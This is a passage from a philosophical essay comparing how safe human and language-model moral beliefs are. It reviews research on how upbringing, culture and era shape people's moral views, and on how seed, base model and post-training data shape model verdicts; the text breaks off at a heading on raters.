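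Dunaway (2021), in *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk*, develops a similar worry about moral realism, which he calls the argument from risk. It has four premises:

1. The word "ought" might have referred to something other than obligation.
2. If so, we could easily be in a world where it does.
3. If we could easily be in such a world, we could easily have had a false belief about what we ought to do.
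4. If we could easily have had such a false belief, our actual beliefs about what we ought to do are not knowledge.

Such shifts are harmless for colour words. If everyone started to call some orange things "red", the word would come to stand for a slightly different range of colours, and people would still mostly apply it correctly. Dunaway calls such words plastic. He thinks realists have to treat moral words as more stable. If another community says that people "ought" to keep all their money, realists want to say that the community is mistaken about obligation. If its word stood for something else, the community might be right about that other thing, and we would not disagree with it.

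But Dunaway thinks this stability has limits. Suppose people ought to give 10% of their income to charity but need not give 25%. Another community uses "ought" for whatever would be best, whether or not anyone can realistically do it. Its "ought" might stand for a different property, which Dunaway calls obligation*, and giving 25% might have that property. Suzy lives there and thinks "it is not the case that one ought to give 25%". She reasons just as she would here, and she sensibly doesn't revise her moral views whenever her neighbours talk differently. But her belief is false because her "ought" stands for obligation*.

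Whether the slaveholders' model is mistaken about slavery depends on how far its meaning of "wrong" has shifted from ours. If the word still refers to wrongness, the model's belief about slavery is false, and the safety objection applies. Realists have good reason to take this view, since they want to say the same about actual slaveholders. If the word instead refers to whatever threatens order on a plantation, "slavery is not wrong" might be true in the model's sense. The model would then have a different concept from ours, and its answer would not be an error about slavery's moral status.

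To be a moral word, a word must also be used in the right way, which for Dunaway means roughly that people use it to settle what to do. A base model that continues a sentence with "wrong" isn't using the word to settle anything, but a model that turns down a request because it would be wrong comes closer. Models also resemble Suzy in that their weights stay the same while the language around them changes. When someone today asks talkie whether an act is "wrong", it isn't obvious whether the word in its reply means what it meant in books from before 1931 or what it means to the person asking.

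Dunaway does not think his argument rules out all moral knowledge. The worlds where "ought" has shifted may be too distant to matter. If one of them is close to a world that is close to ours, we can still know what we ought to do, but we may not know that we know it. Precise beliefs are more at risk than vague ones. A small shift could make it false that one ought to give 10%, but probably not that one ought to give something between 1% and 30%.

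A slight shift in the meaning of "wrong" should not make the belief that slavery is wrong false, because almost anything that could pass for wrongness would include slavery. Such a shift could more easily make a belief about whether people may lie to avoid embarrassment false, and this applies to both people and models.

### Matching a model's training to a person's upbringing

To compare people with models, we need to decide which changes to an upbringing correspond to which changes to a training run. The pairings below are rough analogies, not research findings.

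| Model | Person | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Accidents of development | Genes give a child some dispositions before any experience, while a network's random starting weights contain no moral outlook. |
| Raters | Parents and peers | Parents influence a child from the start. Raters usually judge single answers after the model has learned from the corpus. |
| Corpus | Culture and era | A corpus can include many cultures and centuries, while a child mostly meets one culture in one period. |
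| Written principles | Explicit moral teaching | Developers can use principles to judge or revise thousands of answers. A child can ignore a sermon. |

Naqavi's coin gives Plantinga a different culture, so it doesn't correspond to a new training seed, which is also a matter of chance but leaves the corpus unchanged. The closest human counterpart to a new seed might be identical twins who grow up in the same home and still come to disagree.

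The difference between a corpus and a culture may matter most in judging which cases are close. Large web corpora overlap a great deal, so replacing one with another is a smaller change than moving a child to another society. Replacing a web corpus with the slaveholders' library is a much larger change, because it removes most of what the model would otherwise have read, including the arguments against slavery.

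### Measuring the share of errors

Pritchard tolerates more errors as cases become more distant, which suggests a way to compare two believers who both sometimes go wrong. We sort the close cases into groups according to how much has changed, and give each group a weight w for how much its errors should count. The weights add up to 1. If e is the proportion of cases in a group in which the variant gives a false answer, the error share is

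E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ.

A variant with no settled view adds nothing to e. If we give nearer groups more weight, this formula follows Pritchard's idea that nearer errors matter more, though he does not propose the formula himself.

A small change might be a new random seed for an AI or a different schoolteacher for a person. A medium change might be different raters for the AI or different parents in the same society for the person. A large change might be a different training corpus or being born in a different century.

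| Size of change | Person's error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 6% |
| Middling | 10% | 12% |
| Large | 70% | 65% |

Suppose small changes get a weight of 0.80, medium ones 0.15 and large ones 0.05. The person's error share is then 0.80 × 4% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 8.2%. The model's is 0.80 × 6% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.05 × 65%, or about 9.9%, so the model does worse. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reverse this result, with an error share of 38.8% for the person and 37.3% for the model.

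In this example, which belief is less safe depends only on the weight given to large changes. The model's error rate is two points higher than the person's for small and middling changes and five points lower for large ones. If large changes have weight w, the model's error share minus the person's is 2(1 − w) − 5w = 2 − 7w percentage points. The two shares are equal when w is 2/7, or about 0.29. Anyone who accepts the table's numbers and gives large changes more weight than this will think the person's belief is less safe.

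On Williamson's view, any error in a close case is enough to rule out knowledge, so he would not need to calculate the share of close cases that involve error. That share is useful only for asking whether AI or human moral beliefs are further from being safe.

There is no agreed way to choose the weights. 3:16 AM lists several accounts of closeness that Hawthorne discusses, and they would give different results. One uses the objective chances of physics. On many views, whatever has already happened has a chance of 1, so once training is over, no other run would get any weight. Another account uses similarity, but we would still have to decide which similarities matter.

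A third account gives more weight to cases that are more normal. Training a model only on slaveholders' books would be very unusual, so its errors would get little weight. Growing up in a society that accepted slavery was normal for much of history, so a person's errors might get more. This would favour models, but only if we judged normality for people over thousands of years and for models over the few years in which developers have trained them. If we judged both by present-day conditions, neither set of errors would get much weight. Because the choice of period can reverse the result, we should settle the weights before looking at the error rates.

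## How much do human moral views depend on culture, parents and era?

A developer can retrain a model a hundred times and count how often its verdict changes, but researchers can't raise the same child repeatedly, so nobody has measured how often a person would have formed a mistaken moral belief. Researchers instead compare people whose backgrounds differ mainly in one respect, such as adopted and biological children, or pupils who started school a year apart. These comparisons are evidence that moral views are contingent, meaning that someone would have held a different view if their background had been different, but they don't show which view is mistaken.

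### Parents and genes

Children tend to share their parents' moral and political outlook, but most parents give their children genes as well as an upbringing. Adoption separates the two. Adoptive parents pass on no genes, so if adopted children grow up to resemble them, the likely cause is the home. (Agencies may also place children with families like the ones they came from, which would exaggerate the effect.)

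Earlier work had left open whether parents' influence on political attitudes lasts beyond adolescence. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They found that parents' influence did last for most of the seven attitudes they studied, through both genes and upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing mattered most for general political orientation and egalitarianism.

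Comparing twins is another way to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins have the same genes and fraternal twins share about half, so if identical twins agree more often, genes probably explain the difference. But people tend to marry those who think as they do, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes, so a simple twin study overestimates the influence of the home. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues added parents and other siblings in response to doubts about twin-only data.

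*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) used this fuller design with 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both genes and upbringing. About 17% of the variation came from genes and upbringing together, because parents with a genetic leaning towards authoritarianism also tend to run authoritarian homes. The researchers found no significant effect of parents' upbringing of their children on social dominance orientation.

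This result is hard to reconcile with the adoption study. Social dominance is roughly the opposite of egalitarianism, which was one of the attitudes that adoptive parents seemed to influence most. The two studies used different questions and age groups, and the German survey measured each attitude with only four items, whose answers were not very strongly correlated. It is therefore still uncertain how much parents affect their children's views about equality.

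The German study is also relevant to comparing a new seed with identical twins from the same home. Such twins' disagreements must come from things that happened to one and not the other. After correcting for measurement error, Kandler and colleagues attribute 14% of the variation in authoritarianism and 37% of the variation in social dominance to these individual experiences. Typical differences between people scale with the square root of the variance, so the typical gap between identical twins in authoritarianism is √0.14, or a little over a third, of the gap between two unrelated people. For social dominance, it is √0.37, or about three-fifths.

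As a measure of pure accident, those figures may be too high because they include the effects of different friends and teachers, which are larger changes than a new seed. But they may also be too low. The study found that twins resemble each other in ways that neither their genes nor their parents explain, probably because they influence each other as they grow up, and two variants of the same person in different possible worlds could not do that.

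Parents' influence also depends on whether children recognise their parents' views and want to share them. *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (2021) separates these two steps for political values. Children who are close to their parents are more likely to want to be like them, but no better at recognising what they think. More educated children are more likely to reject whatever they believe their parents think. This independence doesn't necessarily correct mistakes, since children can reject true beliefs as well as false ones.

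These percentages describe differences among people who live in one country at one time. They don't measure how far a particular person's views would change if other parents had raised them. Hardly any German today would defend slavery, so a German twin study of attitudes to slavery would find almost no variation to explain, even if every participant condemned slavery only because they grew up after abolition.

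### Schools and governments

Nazi Germany tried to teach racial hatred to a whole generation. Schools taught it in every subject, Hitler Youth membership was compulsory, and the organisation's official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money.

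About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites by this definition, compared with about 4% of the whole sample. After adjusting for education and other differences among about 4,450 respondents, Voigtländer and Voth found that people born in the 1930s were still 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The gap shrank to 3.9 points when they compared this group only with other people born before 1950.

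The effect was much larger in some places than in others. In the elections of 1890 to 1912, several small parties campaigned on hostility to Jews. In towns where these parties had won an extra ten percentage points of the vote, the additional anti-Semitism of the 1930s generation was about four points greater. Local radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not detectably change the effect. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations caused most of it. This is plausible, but schools taught the same ideology everywhere, so the study could not compare towns with and without that teaching.

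Comparing people by birth decade also doesn't isolate the effect of Nazi teaching. Children born in the 1930s lived through bombing and defeat too, and either might have affected their views. War deaths also distort the comparison. Men born in the 1920s, who had even more years of indoctrination, show no excess of committed anti-Semites, and Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical died in the Waffen-SS. The survivors then spent half a century in a Germany that officially rejected what they had learned. The 10% figure reflects both the deaths and those decades, so it probably understates how many held such views in 1945.

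Differences between regions were even larger. In Hamburg, 10% of people disagreed that Jews living in Germany should have equal rights in all respects, compared with 48% in Lower Bavaria. If denying equal rights is a moral mistake, someone's chance of making it varied nearly fivefold between these regions, though part of the gap may come from differences in age and education.

China's reform of its high-school politics textbooks is a cleaner test. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students who started high school one year apart could have entirely different politics courses. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared neighbouring year groups in provinces that had switched with the same year groups in provinces that had not. This controls for lasting differences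 between provinces and for any trend that affected all young people.

The new books made students trust government officials more, see China as more democratic and become more sceptical of free markets and unrestrained democracy. These attitudes shifted by 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a median student to about the 54th to 58th percentile. On the median question, the books persuaded about 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held the view the government wanted. Some lessons failed altogether. The books promoted concern for the environment, but students who used them were, if anything, slightly less inclined to favour it.

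Most of these attitudes are political, and some are beliefs about facts, such as how common bribery is. The students were also unusual, because they had won places at one of China's most selective universities, which has a reputation for liberal discussion, and they could read other views online. Their results suggest that changing one textbook shifts opinion a little among people who have access to other sources. The German results suggest that a much more thorough programme can still affect people's views sixty years later, especially where it confirms what others around them already think.

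### Societies that judge the same act differently

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told the same stories to 322 people in ten societies to see how far moral judgment varies between cultures. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and a rural community in Eastern Europe. In the stories, someone hit another person, took a bag, poisoned a well or ate a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the act was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it.

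Overall, the odds that people judged an act one point more harshly on a five-point scale were about five times as high when it was deliberate or motivated. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. The effect also varied between societies and was largest in the two Western ones. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, and among the Himba, who herd cattle in southern Africa, intention made no significant difference overall. But with about 30 people from each society, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

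In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against the view that some cultures do not care about intentions. In every society in the earlier study, which Barrett led, the person's reasons excused some harms, such as hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket during a fire. The societies differed mainly over which reasons excused which acts. In Los Angeles, people almost entirely excused a man who poisoned a water supply with a substance he thought was safe. In some other societies, people judged him nearly as harshly as if he had known it was dangerous.

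Ethnographies show the same pattern. Barrett and Saxe describe a search of them for rules of strict liability, which impose the same penalty or compensation whether a harm was deliberate or accidental. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 had some such rule, typically for killings. Norms of collective guilt, under which a whole family may answer for one member's act, appeared in 45 of 71. But a society with a strict rule for one offence often considers intentions when judging others. Astuti and Bloch (2015) explain in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose.

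*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local leaders approved of it. If a leader's approval can soften someone's judgment of a story they have just heard, living a whole life under magistrates who enforced slavery might well soften their judgment of slavery even more.

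Other moral views hardly vary between cultures. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of 962 passages that expressed a judgment, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a display of dominance.

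This agreement is impressive, but it concerns a limited question. The records do not cover all seven behaviours in every society, and a passage that praises loyalty does not show what people would sacrifice for it or who they counted as members of the group. A slaveholder could sincerely praise every item on Curry's list and still think none of it applied to the people he owned.

### Eras and generations

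Moral opinion within one country can change greatly in a single lifetime, though not on every question. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. In the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, the share who thought that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from about one in ten in 1973 to nearly six in ten in 2018. Over the same years, the share who thought extramarital sex was always wrong stayed between roughly seven and eight in ten.

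A change like this can happen because adults change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older ones. If adults often revise the views they grew up with, a person's variant who was born into a prejudiced generation would have a reasonable chance of rejecting its mistakes. If they seldom do, being born a few decades earlier could be enough to leave that variant with a false belief for life.

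Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested these two accounts in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They examined 183 attitudes and behaviours using General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, which questioned the same people three times over four years. If people update their views, someone who changes their answer between the first and second interviews should tend to repeat the new answer in the third, whereas someone with a settled disposition should tend to return to the old one. The results were mixed but fitted the settled-dispositions account better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

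Almost everyone who was an adult in 1958 had died by 2021, so replacement alone could have produced most of the change in views on interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey's results do not show that it did, because four years is a short time and their data start long after the civil rights movement. But they count against Bogardus's view that people typically come to reject racial intolerance by reflecting on it. If reflection were that effective, we might expect more adults to change their minds and not change back.

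### Is it a moral disagreement?

Two societies can judge a practice differently without disagreeing about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which one society may accept and another reject. Both judgments could be true if conditions in the two societies differ and each judgment is only about the society that makes it. People who share the same moral principles can also reach opposite conclusions about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder.

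Some of the cultural differences over intention may be like this. According to Barrett and Saxe, Ku Waru speakers in Papua New Guinea argue in legal disputes that only God can know why someone committed an offence. Someone could believe that and still think intentions matter morally. Their disagreement with a judge in Los Angeles would then be about what a court can find out.

Factual mistakes also lie behind much anti-Semitism. Someone may deny Jews equal rights because Nazi teachers told them that Jews secretly controlled the world. But it doesn't matter for safety whether a false moral belief began with a false factual one. The pupil still gets a moral question wrong, and someone who now gets it right could have been taught the same thing.

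Other differences are harder to explain away. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more accepting of violence in response to an insult than those in the North. They traced this to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for violent revenge helped protect a man's animals. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively conclude that the disagreement might survive careful reflection, because neither side need be ignorant of any relevant fact. Cohen and Nisbett did not ask people to reflect systematically on their views, so it is hard to know whether those views would have changed.

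Many of the surveys also measure attitudes that are less specific than moral beliefs. One item in the German twin study is the statement that the keys to a good life are "obedience, discipline, and virtue". If someone strongly agrees, it is hard to say exactly which moral proposition they believe, let alone whether it is false. A score on such a scale might change by half a point without any change in the person's moral judgments.

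### Which moral views vary most?

People's views on some moral claims depend much more on their background than their views on others. None of the studies was designed to sort claims this way, so the following grouping is rough.

| Claim | Where views mainly differ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is good to help relatives and return favours. | Almost nowhere | Curry and colleagues' 60 societies |
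| Children should learn obedience and respect for convention. | Between families in one society | Kandler and colleagues' twins, for a general attitude of this kind |
| Society should be more equal. | Between families, and even between twins | Twin and adoption studies, which conflict about parents |
| An honest mistake excuses a serious harm. | Between societies | Barrett and colleagues' ten societies |
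| People of different races may marry. | Between generations | Gallup polls from 1958 to 2021 |
| Slavery is wrong. | Between centuries | Historical laws and writings |

The moral views that vary least are general and don't specify whom they apply to. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to return a favour, but most people took much longer to accept that they could owe anything to a slave or a foreigner. Several of the largest changes in moral views, over slavery, interracial marriage and the rights of Jews, concern whether people outside one's own group are owed the same as those inside it.

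There are no opinion polls from the eighteenth century, but slavery was legal across much of the world then, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. Today, almost any change of parents or school within a country such as Germany would leave a person's opposition to slavery intact, but moving their birth back three hundred years might change it. In terms of the error share, this belief's error rate is probably close to zero for small and medium changes and high for large ones.

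Even small differences can lead people to different views about equality. Identical twins from the same home sometimes disagree about whether some groups should rank above others.

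## How much do model verdicts depend on seed, corpus and raters?

The closest thing a language model has to an identical twin is a second model whose training differed only in its random seed. A developer could train a hundred such twins and ask each whether slavery is wrong, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. Researchers have instead varied the seed, the base model, the post-training data and the raters separately, mostly in small models, and have usually measured something other than moral verdicts. Their results give a rough idea of which changes matter most, but applying them to a belief about slavery takes some care.

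### Changing only the seed

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new models which, together with five existing ones, give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents, the same code and the same settings. The seed changed only the starting weights and the way the software shuffled the documents and packed them into batches.

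Average scores hardly depended on the seed. Models of the same size got about the same proportion of questions right on tests such as school science, except for two of the ten largest models, whose training had become unstable for a while. But two students can both score 60% by getting different questions right, so van der Wal and colleagues also compared the models' answers to each question. They used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

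κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the proportion of questions to which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the proportion we would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. When the researchers compared each model with the run that used seed 0, kappa ended up at about 0.5. If every question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5% of the questions. They disagree on the other 37.5%, and at least one of them is wrong each time.

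Agreement between seeds (kappa) peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Meanwhile, each model's answers grew closer to its final ones, so models that differed only in seed were settling on partly different answers.

If moral verdicts varied this much, they would often be true only by luck. But these models were guessing at much of what they were asked, and on the harder tests none did better than chance. A model that has learned an answer well will probably give it whatever the seed, so most of the disagreement is likely about questions the models could not answer. "Is slavery wrong?" is an easy question for a model trained on modern text, because so much of that text condemns slavery. The kappa of 0.5 is probably a better guide to agreement on questions where the training text is divided, such as euthanasia.

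The models are also tiny. Talkie, itself small by present standards, has more than thirty times as many parameters as the largest of them. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds differed. The predictions first became much more alike and then moved sharply apart. Late in training, they slowly became more alike again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Large models with different seeds may therefore agree more often than the small ones.

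This is only partly reassuring, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions converged more reliably for common words and function words, such as "the", than for rare words and content words. A moral verdict usually depends on a content word, such as "wrong" or "permissible". Two models could make almost identical predictions throughout a long reply about slavery and still differ on that word.

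The closest *PolyPythias* comes to testing values is measuring gender stereotyping. Scores varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. Anyone who repeats the experiment with moral questions will face the same problem, because a badly worded question can make a stable model look inconsistent.

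### Swapping the post-training data

The seed also affects post-training, where the evidence comes from larger models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each three times on the same example answers with different seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to bring out the bias.

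The scores varied slightly more between seeds than the models' factual knowledge did, but Itzhak and colleagues still describe the effect of the seed as small. They then trained each base model on the examples originally meant for the other. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared examples, which suggests that the examples were not the main cause of the biases. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two public sets of examples.

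The list covered cognitive biases rather than moral verdicts, although it included stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. Post-training may influence moral verdicts more than it influenced these biases, because developers train models to give acceptable answers to moral questions but don't usually train them to have or avoid a framing effect.

The experiment also can't show which feature of the base model matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. Each came from a single pretraining run, so some of the difference between them could be due to their pretraining seeds.

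### The base model behind the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the base model can influence a verdict through both the model that gives the answer and the reward model that scores it.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for this influence in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead of the best, and recorded its scores for possible one-word answers. They sorted the answers using word lists that psychologists had compiled for studying values.

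The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the Gemma group's ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama group's included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The groups also differed on words from a dictionary of moral terms. For questions about the best thing, the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

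Different developers had trained these ten models on different comparisons, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training and never closed. In other runs, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, most of the difference disappeared only with roughly 100,000 or more.

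Some gaps lasted even longer. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured words about relationships even more strongly than the Gemma one did, and after 100,000 comparisons it still differed from both of the others. Christian and colleagues also found that a striking gap remained between Llama and Gemma models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model, which may partly explain the gap.

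Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain these results. Christian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) with versions of Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion). In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", though the pairings aren't fully independent, because companies often train the smaller models in a family on the outputs of the larger ones. The gap between the families also tended to grow with model size. In contrast, Fehlauer and colleagues found that among models that differed only in their seeds, the larger ones ended up more alike. The two teams measured different things, but if both patterns hold for moral verdicts, the verdicts of larger models will depend less on the seed and more on the choice of base model.

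This difference doesn't show that either family is wrong. Someone who ranks love highest and someone who ranks freedom highest may agree about every moral question that has a definite answer. The difference is more likely to matter for safety from error when the two values conflict. For example, a model that puts relationships first might be more likely to say that a family may overrule an adult who refuses medical treatment. Christian and colleagues didn't test such cases.

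### When the training answers take sides

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, set out to give models particular opinions, which nobody did in the experiments described so far. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which the majorities of two groups, differing in party, education or religion, gave different answers. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

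For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets. The share of answers from the first group's majority rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the rest came from the other group's majority. Each training question appeared in 25 paraphrases, and the researchers held back other questions for testing.

They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways. All five began with training on example answers. One used only that, and the other four added comparisons, rewards or both, in either order. In the reward stage, the model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that earn more reward than the rest more likely.

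Let p be the share of the training answers that came from the first group. If the trained model matches the first group's majority on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, its agreement with the first group is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Amplification measures how far the model exaggerates the imbalance in its training answers:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p is more than 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p is less than 0.5.

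A positive score means the model leans further towards the larger side than its training answers did. The next table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B and the two political parties. The shares describe only the last stage of training, because the earlier stages used equal numbers of answers from each side.

| Stages of training | Democratic share of answers | Agreement with Democrats | Amplification |
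|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Examples, comparisons | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Examples, rewards | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Examples, rewards, comparisons | 60% | 77% | +17 points |
| Examples, comparisons, rewards | 80% | 74% | −6 points |

All three base models amplified the imbalance, and so did the models trained on answers from different educational and religious groups. The stages of training affected amplification more than the choice of base model did. Amplification was weakest when the reward stage came last, after the comparison stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons makes a model so confident that its trial answers are nearly all the same, which leaves few differences to reward.

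Liu and colleagues found amplification in the probabilities the models gave to all the options as well as in their final choices. The amplification therefore can't be explained only by models always giving their most likely answer, which would make a slight preference on every question look overwhelming.

On questions outside the training sets, the models still leaned towards the group that had supplied more of the answers, though less strongly. Most of the shift happened as the first group's share of the answers rose from 30% to 70%, and more one-sided training sets had little further effect. A model can therefore learn a general outlook from opinions on roughly a hundred questions and apply it to new ones.

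When the models reasoned before answering, most of the exaggeration disappeared, and their agreement with a group roughly matched that group's share of the training answers. This bears on Bogardus's suggestion that moral beliefs are safer when they come from reflection. If reflection worked independently of what a model had learned, its verdicts should have stopped following the training answers, but the verdicts still followed them. This isn't a strong test, though, because a different model, GPT-5.4, wrote the reasoning that Liu and colleagues used in this part of the experiment.

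In the party experiment, the training answers mattered far more than the post-training seed. The standard deviation of the agreement score across three seeds, averaged over the eleven training sets, was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the base model and the stages of training. Changing the data from all Republican to all Democratic answers moved one model's agreement with Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99.

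But the agreement score is a total, and totals were steady in *PolyPythias* too. Two models could each side with Democrats on 60 questions out of 100 but have only 20 of those questions in common. Finding out whether a particular verdict is safe requires comparing the models' answers question by question.

These models may also have hardly acquired opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so that a model trained on more Democratic answers now agreed less with Democrats. Many of the questions offered a scale, such as from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the models had apparently learned to favour numbers at one end of it. If an answer changes from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" because the options were reversed, it does not reflect much of a belief.

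A model can acquire another model's preferences by training on its answers, even when those answers express no opinion. Liu and colleagues took pairs of trained models with opposite leanings and had each model answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as maths problems. They then trained smaller models on these answers. On average, the smaller models' agreement scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points, in the same direction as their teachers' scores, which were about 63 points apart. The effect is small, but a developer who trains a model on another model's maths solutions would not expect any effect on its politics.

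### Which stage of training sets a model's views?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training to see when their views changed. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies that a model generated. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed.

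Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive reply by 15 points and left neutral replies almost unchanged. The models were copying the tone of their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and hold conversations, not to give them a view about immigration.

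Later training on standard sets of comparisons changed stances much less. The replies raters preferred usually differed from the ones they rejected in style or length, and seldom in the position they took. On abortion, none of the three algorithms Bhatia and colleagues tried moved any stance by more than 13 points. They call the overall effect minimal, which seems slightly too strong, since one algorithm raised supportive replies about climate change by 27 points.

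Comparisons can shift a model's views more when the two replies take opposite sides. Bhatia and colleagues used another model to help write a supportive and an opposed reply to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the supportive ones as better. One algorithm then raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, and another raised it by 15. A third, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, left its support unchanged. The same ratings could therefore produce quite different models, depending on which algorithm the developer chose.

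Many of these changes were towards neutrality, which matters for safety because a variant with no settled view adds nothing to the error share. A variant trained on Alpaca is more likely to take a side, and so it can be wrong. The choice of training examples may determine whether a model has a moral belief at all, as well as which one it has.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that example answers largely determine a model's values, while Itzhak and colleagues and Christian and colleagues emphasise the base model. These conclusions are compatible if post-training determines a model's answers to the questions it covers and the base model determines the rest. Immigration, for example, comes up often in example conversations, but few raters compare "love" with "freedom", and few examples deal with the framing effect. Liu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because their training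 data had a weaker effect on questions it didn't cover.

The base model and post-training probably both push toward condemning slavery, because modern web text mostly condemns it and so do the people who write and rate the post-training examples. A developer could change either the base model or the post-training without getting a model that approved of slavery, if the other stayed the same and was strong enough to prevail.

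### Different groups of raters

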